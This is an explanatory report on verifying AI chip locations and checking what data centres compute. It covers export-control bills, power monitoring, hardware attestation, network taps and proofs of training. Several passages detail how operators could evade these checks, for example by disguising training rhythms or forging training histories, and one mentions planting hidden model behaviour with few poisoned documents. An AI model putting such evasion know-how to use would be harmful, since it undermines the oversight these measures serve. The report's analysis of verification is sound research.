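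CSET's advice on who should run the checks addresses some of those shortcomings. A chip can change hands several times, and each seller may assume that the next one is keeping track. CSET would therefore make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and for reporting any that are elsewhere. That body could be BIS (the US export control agency), the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers, so that companies with an interest in the result don't produce it.

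In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a July 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar looks for methods that the government could introduce within about a year. Avellar considers similar ways to check location but is more willing to accept imperfect ones. The guide keeps video inspections as a cheaper option, while acknowledging that they are easier to stage than a visit. Pings would run routinely, and an anomaly would lead to a video call or an inspection. On this view, a method can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even when some smugglers still get past it.

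The two studies differ less than their conclusions about video suggest. CSET asks whether a method can satisfy a legal requirement by itself, whereas Avellar combines several layers of checks for an agency short of money. A video call is a poor substitute for an inspection, but it may help officials decide which suspicious sites to visit first.

Avellar also includes checks on who buys a chip and how they plan to use it, which CSET's four criteria do not cover. Exporters could search company records for hidden owners, or compare a buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. An accredited auditor could do some of this work for BIS, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

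### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. This mechanism could include regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. A company's attestation is much weaker than a chip's, because the company is simply giving its own assurance that its chips are where they should be, which is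 what the regulator wants to check.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the verification method, so the department could require timed replies to independent servers or accept an annual list. The requirement for "reliable verification" gives the department good grounds to reject the list, but the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law.

Nvidia's trade association objects mainly on grounds of feasibility and called the tracking requirements untested. But Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America notes that this goes further than anything Nvidia has admitted publicly.

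Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but Nvidia's own products now support it. On 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Voltgrid News reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. It uses data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Checking location at this scale is evidently feasible. The industry's objection that such checks are "untested" is stronger when applied to whether they would work against a determined smuggler.

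Making the software a condition of sale also gives neoclouds a reason to use it, which they lacked while it was optional. But Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it profits from selling to the customers it would be checking. CSET's independent operator would avoid that conflict. Huang told the Senate in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

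Other critics think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March text describes on-site audits as "periodic". An owner who knows when auditors are coming can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors insist on short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, accepts that "periodic" does not have to mean at regular intervals. The Commerce Department could therefore solve the problem by making visits unpredictable in its regulations, but the word does not require it to do so.

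Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which were shorter in the 2025 version. If smuggling continued at the estimated rate of 2024 and 2025, about 225,000 more chips would reach China during the year the department has to act, though it could act sooner. Even a prompt rule would do little about chips already in China, because it would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect.

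Nvidia has also warned about kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A company could still add such a mechanism voluntarily.

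The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it to the defence bill along with two other export measures, and Beijing objected that the package threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

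Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. It describes the Chip Security Act as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring is a concern because inventory tools failed CSET's security criterion. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 7 December, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass it without delay.

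### Chips in crates and customers abroad

Chips can't respond to timing checks while they are packed in crates. Avellar notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when a reseller can most easily send them elsewhere. American authorities have tried to partly fill this gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Each device follows a particular shipment, so it can help investigators who already have a suspect.

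A chip that never checks in can also give investigators a lead, if somebody knows when and where it should have appeared. CSET has proposed that one body keep track of every chip, which would provide that information. Investigators would still have to distinguish smuggled chips from those not yet in use because their owners are waiting for a finished building or a power connection.

A running chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, a claim that Nvidia's software has weakened. The Singapore objection is harder to answer, because more precise timing would not show who is using the chip.

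Chinese developers do not need to smuggle chips if they can rent them over the internet. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already described remote access as a "path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports. Stricter location checks could increase demand for rented chips by making smuggled ones more expensive.

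In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The rule took effect on 19 November (AiSeek 2026, *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025*) and concerns Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide and supports a law that would give it a firmer legal basis.

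Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 5,000 chips to a company registered in Singapore, whose real owner is in Beijing. Every chip would pass a location check, and every reply would be genuine. An investigator would need the rental contracts, payment records and evidence of who owns the Singapore company. Avellar's methods for uncovering hidden owners would help, though they work best before a sale and can't monitor a customer afterwards. The guide suggested in July that if the government began to regulate cloud access, cloud providers might also compare customers' stated purposes with their real business. The government has since begun to regulate it.

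Even a customer with a verified owner may use chips in ways its contract forbids. A location check can't detect this, because a chip's signature is equally valid and reaches the landmark server equally quickly whether the chip is translating text or training a new model.

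## Can outsiders check what a data centre computes without seeing its secrets?

Enforcing a limit on AI development would require checking what chips do as well as where they are. The United States and China, for example, might each declare their large data centres and promise that some will only serve existing models, while others will train new ones only up to an agreed size. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code or copy its model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says such information could one day be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to be able to agree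 on a halt.

The verifier must confirm that the declared jobs ran as described and that the same chips did nothing else important. Chips at undeclared sites are a separate problem. Inspectors and power meters can work from outside the machines. Other methods rely on the AI chip itself, a second processor sealed in beside it, or devices that record traffic between servers.

### A compute account

One way to look for hidden work is to treat computing power like money. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did in a month, subtracts the jobs that the operator declared, and asks about the rest. The estimate is

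number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

A hypothetical site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Over thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the site would perform about 10^25 FLOP. If the declared jobs account for 95% of this, up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP could be hidden.

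That would be enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. It is a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the operator would have to hide work at the same rate for 20 months to reach the threshold at this site.

That bound depends heavily on the assumed 40% efficiency. If the operator's engineers achieve 50%, the site performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the extra 2.6 × 10^24, five times the gap the verifier was worried about, goes uncounted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends assuming the highest efficiency achievable in practice, and notes that training runs commonly reach about 50%.

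If the verifier assumes a high level of efficiency, honest operators can look guilty. An operator that achieves 35% when the verifier assumes 40% will be unable to account for an eighth of the output the verifier expects. Its lower efficiency may have a good reason, since services that answer customers quickly often use their chips less efficiently. The same paper suggests that the verifier help such operators reach the assumed efficiency, which would also cut their electricity bills.

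Even an accurate account limits only the amount of hidden computing. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The hidden 5% could therefore be enough to fine-tune a model several times, even if the original training had taken the site's entire monthly output. The operator could also run a model it already had. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so 5 × 10^23 FLOP would let a model with 100 billion parameters process up to 2.5 trillion tokens.

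*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working draft from June, argues that FLOP totals are insufficient, partly because of the rules that rival states might agree on. For example, they might require approval of every model before use, or forbid using AI for covert influence campaigns. Neither a FLOP total nor the split between training and serving would reveal much about whether a country was following such rules.

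### Counting chips and watching the doors

The number of chips is the easiest part of the account to check. Inspectors can compare each chip's identifier with a register, seal the servers, and install cameras to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies a chip. Guards from both sides can watch what goes through the doors, much as American inspectors did outside the Soviet missile factory.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that counting chips and installing cameras would take less than a year to prepare, and joint perimeter monitoring less than two years. They thought most of the other methods they studied would need years of research. Their main practical conclusion is that access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, says that inspections could begin almost immediately, but would require a more detailed agreement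 because foreigners would have to enter the buildings.

Staff are another source of evidence, because a hidden project needs engineers and some of them may object to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring the operator to regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out.

Inspectors can see how a running server is connected, though not what it is computing. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the model's weights. A chip that answers customers' questions mainly needs a connection for text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code.

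For example, the gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over a link limited to 1 megabyte per second would take more than two days. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each.

However, developers are learning to train models over much slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that reduced the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of 100. In the example above, an exchange would then take 33 minutes. That may be tolerable, because INTELLECT-1's developers synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. Verifiers could slow the links further, but even the original limits might rule out services that handle images or video.

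### Reading the power meter

A verifier can use its own power meter on the cable entering a building, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's chips. Training shows up on the meter because thousands of chips compute in step and pause together about once a second to exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which caused swings of tens of megawatts. Serving customer requests produces a much less regular pattern because they arrive at all sorts of times.

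In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided one in October, using simulated data centres. The paper's software follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, which happens in real runs when chips overheat or networks become congested. Using five-minute recordings with only two power readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

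A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings, which cut the rate to about 0.1% for a whole day.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Adding random pauses hid only 24% of the recordings and made training take about 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step worked best. This did not slow the chips down, but it made the model learn less from the same data. In an experiment with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to get the same result, though large models may respond differently.

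The software still detected 87% of these disguised runs within a day, averaged over randomly chosen rhythms. Runs at about 0.9 to 1.3 cycles per second were the hardest to detect, and for 25 of the 200 runs tested, the evidence would not have accumulated however long the verifier watched. An operator who knew this could probably hide a run by choosing a rhythm that is hard to detect, though this would require extra computing.

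A smaller hidden run might not need a disguise. Kimpson and colleagues set their alarm using simulated sites that already spent 5% of their AI power on small training runs and another 5% on fine-tuning, so it is meant not to go off for training on about the scale of the unexplained 5% in the compute account. The alarm would also be of little help at a site where the agreement allowed large training runs, because those runs would set it off.

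The method also needs a trial in a real data centre, where other machines may have a similar rhythm. Power supplies and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal. In the simulations, suppressing the power swings at certain frequencies roughly halved the detection rate. The operator would normally own the power supplies and batteries, so inspectors would have to examine them as well as guard the meter.

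### What today's chips can attest

A chip's own report could be far more detailed than a reading from the cable outside. Nvidia's H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts and can attest to what it loaded. In principle, an operator could use such reports to show that it had run a required safety test or had stayed below a limit on training, without disclosing the model.

These features are already on sale, but cloud customers use them to protect their data from other customers and from the company that rents out the machine. An arms-control verifier would need them to work against the machine's owner, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says would take further research and development. The largest training runs use thousands of chips. The paper reports that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although the company had suggested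 adding this in its next generation.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's attestation and related security technologies in 2024.

Designers generally assume a state with its own laboratory could defeat the protection on a chip in its possession. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear seals do. Attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a state, so the paper treats a weakness planted by a state during design or manufacture as the greater threat, since it could affect every chip in a production run. Cankaya is stricter and advises each side to distrust any processor it did not make, even after inspecting it.

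Chips also report simpler readings, such as their temperature, power use and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained software to recognise ML training from nine such readings, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip and spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the software in response. The software was right 98.2% of the time overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

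These readings would help a cloud company find out whether a customer was secretly training a model. The company controls the machine, so the customer can disguise the job but can't easily falsify the readings. In a rival state's data centre, the operator controls the machine, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need hardware that stops the operator from altering or replacing the readings.

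### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record which data the chip used, and sign a report for the verifier. It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to let the chip join a larger group of chips. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.

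The guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, which should make it easier to secure. If its designers published the design, both sides could study it. Its rules could also be changed later without replacing the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that it would need a reliable clock for time-based rules and enough speed to do its checks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet published a measurement of how much it would slow the AI chip.

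Trust is a harder problem than speed. The verifier has to believe that the operator can't get into the box, and the operator has to believe that the box isn't a spying device or a hidden off-switch. A published design helps only if both sides can confirm that the processor in the box matches it. Cankaya points out that some malicious changes to a chip are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

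FlexHEG's designers expect early versions to compromise on security, and say that a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve. The device is therefore better suited to an agreement between governments that have time to develop it together than to one that has to start next year.

### Taps that send out only hashes

Cankaya's design tries to avoid needing any processor that both governments trust. It uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and would work roughly as follows:

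1. A glass splitter copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers. The copy goes to a tap supplied by the verifier.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. The operator receives the same outgoing signal and recalculates the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaving.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a list of what each part was, such as a customer's question or a file transfer.
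4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a guarded room inside the data centre, which has no ordinary network connection.
5. Three small computer clusters in the room re-run the work. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. Otherwise the two sides investigate.

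Both sides would need to inspect the splitters and the one-way links, but these contain only simple optical parts and no computer logic. A rule could also change without new hardware, because the verifier could load a different test in the guarded room and apply it to old traffic.

The hashes stop the operator from changing the record later. They also reduce the input problem, because the verifier's device records the traffic directly and the operator only labels it. But the tap misses anything that travels by another route, such as a radio signal or a faint signal on the power line. Cankaya would use filters, shielding and jamming to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits per second, which is easier than preventing them completely. People would also have to guard the equipment.

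Checking a random sample reduces the work of inspection, as it did in the New START missile inspections. If one job in a thousand breaks the rules, checking 3,000 jobs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.999^3000), almost regardless of the site's size.

Random checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than rare abuse. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day. If 1,000 of those requests helped to plan an illegal operation, 3,000 random checks would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding any of them.

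A check can fail even if the operator hasn't cheated. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so re-running a job can give a different answer. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by recording details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. A mismatch could still come from a faulty component or a mistake in the checking software. An operator who can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction won't be deterred from cheating, but the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The design requires the two sides to agree on an investigation procedure in advance, but doesn't specify one.

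Network taps are easier to use for serving models than for training them. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained group, so the verifier can tap the group's connection to the outside. A large training run may fill the whole site, so the verifier would have to tap either the site's outside connections or the much faster links inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key or some other arrangement for checking it.

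Cankaya calls the plan a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. Engineers have started work on some parts of it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers. That team has the final say on the technical test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a supplier's demonstration.

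### New chips or retrofits?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Its list does not include network taps. The ratings for the other methods discussed here show how much of the technology is still on paper:

| Method | Rating in April 2026 | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Its inspectors and their continued access |
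| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Its meter and the wiring between the meter and the chips |
| Attestation that can resist a state | Requires research and development | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against its owner |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | The guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires research and development | The counter and the software that reads it |

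One author assigned the ratings from published work, without a panel of experts. Secret government or company projects may be further ahead. But the pattern matches Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates.

New chips take years to develop and install widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for enough data centres to install them. It puts the total at six to eight years or more, so mechanisms begun in 2026 would be in wide use by 2032 at the earliest. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, chip production will by around then have spread to too many places for a few governments to impose a design on everyone. Replacing existing chips sooner would be expensive. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

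FlexHEG could be built around existing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test this version in less than two years, compared with three to five for one built into the chip. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Nobody has yet built a complete system to compare with these targets.

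*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that external devices will leave larger margins of error than good on-chip features eventually could. It describes them as most suitable for the early years of an agreement, when missing a small share of a site's computing may be tolerable. Missing that share will become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with less computing. If the agreement lasts, governments could start with inspectors, meters and taps, and add better chips as old ones wear out.

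## Can a cryptographic proof show how a model was trained?

A developer who publishes the hash of a training log commits to one account of the run, but that account may be false. A training transcript contains the data, code and saved intermediate models, so a verifier can check much more by recomputing parts of the run and seeing whether they produce the same weights.

Recomputation exposes the data and the weights to whoever does it. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace it and keep both secret. Researchers have produced such proofs for training steps on small networks and for fine-tuning steps on large ones, but nobody has yet proved the full training of a large language model.

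### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer would save the weights at regular intervals and record which data the model saw in between. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief, who would have only the final weights, would need about as much computing to invent a convincing history as the original training took.

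Their verifier recomputed only the largest changes in the weights, where they expected a fake to show, and accepted small differences from the saved result. A forger who knows this can compute the largest changes honestly and fake the rest, much as Volkswagen's engineers prepared for a test they knew in advance. In 2022 another team forged training histories with much less computation than training takes. In 2023 Fang and colleagues, who included several of the original authors, found forgeries that took even less. They concluded that nobody could prove the method secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

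Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to arms control in 2023. In his scheme, each AI chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights it is working on. Inspectors collect these hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner must produce a training transcript that accounts for each one. A big run is hard to hide because it occupies many chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The scheme depends on chips that store accurate hashes even if their owner tries to interfere.

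Later that year Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether the declared data produced the weights. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. If the transcript lists certain documents just before the 40th save, the 40th saved model should predict those documents unusually well. The test is fast because the verifier runs the saved models instead of retraining them.

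In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this test with their own method and found that the test can't reliably detect extra training data. If a developer trains on everything in the transcript and also on secret documents, the declared documents still leave the expected traces.

### Replaying a random sample

Recomputing parts of the run, or replay, can catch secret additions, because the extra data change the weights. It works as follows:

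1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves the model's state at the end of each one. The state includes the weights and the running averages that the training software carries from step to step.
2. The developer publishes one hash that covers all the saved states, the data, the code and the random seeds.
3. The verifier then picks segments at random.
4. For each of them, the developer hands over the starting state and the data. The verifier checks both against the published hash.
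5. The verifier runs the segment and compares the result with the next saved state.

The order matters because a developer who knew the chosen segments in advance could run those honestly and invent the others. Each saved state ends one segment and begins the next, so altering a state in the middle affects two segments.

If the developer has altered a fraction *f* of the segments, a random pick misses them with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* independent picks miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of detection is

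1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 5% of the segments altered and 100 replayed, the chance is 99.4%. With one altered segment in 10,000, it is 1%.

| Share of segments altered | Chance of detection, 100 replayed | Chance of detection, 1,000 replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A developer who wants to report half the true amount of computing has to falsify a large part of the transcript, so checking even a small sample will expose the lie. Planting a hidden behaviour in the model may take far fewer changes. Liu and Sharma cite research that found the number of malicious documents needed to do this stays nearly constant as models grow. The same documents take up a smaller share of the segments in a longer run. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad segment among 10,000, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 of them.

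Replaying 100 segments out of 10,000 takes 1% of the original computing, but the developer has to keep all 10,000 saved states in case the verifier asks for them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Ten thousand copies would fill 8.1 petabytes, not counting the running averages. The developer could save fewer states, but each replay would then take longer.

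Liu and Sharma reduce this burden by keeping a short fingerprint of the weights at every update. Their software calculates a fixed set of weighted sums and hashes them. It also replays a random 1% of the updates in full during training. Anyone altering the weights between updates would have to change a great many at once to keep the sums the same. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer than usual.

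All of this happens on a computer that the trainer controls. To stop the trainer from faking the records, Liu and Sharma put the signing keys and checks in a program with deliberately obscured code, and they assume the trainer can't extract the keys or alter the program. A well-known scheme for hiding keys this way was published in 2002, and cryptographers broke it within two years. Their assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma have built, but it is much less safe against a government or a large company with a strong reason to cheat. They also describe a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead, but it would be slower.

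### Why exact replay is hard

Even when a developer is honest, replaying the training on real hardware may not reproduce the saved weights to the last bit, so a verifier can't rely on simply comparing two hashes.

As with any re-run job, the order of the additions affects the rounding. A machine that kept three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010. An AI chip runs thousands of small calculations side by side and often adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The next training step can then start from slightly different weights than in the original run, and the difference can grow.

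Engineers can force the chip to use a fixed order. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight Nvidia H100s, training slowed by 1.6% with 2,048-token passages and by 8.2% with 8,192-token passages. Larger runs often split a single calculation across several chips in a server, and a fixed order slows them more. For large messages between those chips, the settings that guaranteed the same result every time cut bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The verifier also needs to know how the developer's chip model adds and rounds, because this varies between chip models.

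Chips occasionally produce wrong results without raising an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000. If these were spread over 10,000 segments, a verifier who replayed 100 segments would find roughly one to ten mismatches even if the developer were honest.

The alternative is to accept small differences between the original run and the replay. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that compares the gradients from the two runs and sets the tolerance according to how far honest runs differ in practice. This lets developers keep their fast software, but it also leaves room to cheat, because a tolerance that looks negligible in one segment may add up over a whole run. Rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them add up to only about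 100 times the size of one. A cheat who used the full tolerance in the same direction in each of 10,000 segments could push the weights 10,000 times as far as the tolerance for a single segment. Later training may undo part of that push, so this figure doesn't measure the actual damage.

Replaying smaller pieces leaves less room for differences to build up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The method hashes the intermediate results between blocks of layers, so the customer can recheck a few layers of a few steps instead of a whole segment.

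Few people have seriously tried to defeat any of this. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that nobody has started red-teaming recomputation (hiring experts to attack it), and that work on the security of the servers that would do the recomputing is "not on track". Lucid sells verification technology and wants to build the missing tests, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

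### Turning training into equations

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer do the recomputing and convince the verifier that the result is right. The developer's software first rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Multiplication and addition translate easily, but other functions in a neural network don't, so the software lists their permitted inputs and outputs in a table and proves that every pair it used is in the table. It then commits to all the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them.

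Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks a claimed product *C* = *A* × *B* with about three million. The verifier picks a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and tests whether

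*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which also works when the verifier can't see the grids. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says that sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

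A proof saves the verifier work, but the prover has to do far more work than in ordinary training. AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that one system allocated a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory for a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, and fitted on one chip only because it handled the layers one at a time.

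Proofs of training have advanced furthest where most of the model stays fixed:

- *zkDL* (2023) proved one update of a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second.
- Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds for one update of an image-recognition network of similar size, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. The verifier could check the proof in 0.13 seconds.
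- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't give the model's size.
- VeriLoRA, published in 2026, proved the same kind of step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

These times come from different machines and different kinds of proof, so they do not show a steady trend. The jump from 10 million parameters to 13 billion also overstates the progress, because the later systems leave the original weights unchanged and train only an add-on. For proofs of updates to a whole model, the largest model so far still has tens of millions of parameters at most.

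At 249 seconds a step, one chip would take about 29 days to prove 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with about 40 minutes to do the fine-tuning itself. Sharing the work among many chips would be faster, but the developer would still pay for all the chip time. With an overhead of 1,000 times, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost $100 billion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead for full training at roughly 500,000 times.

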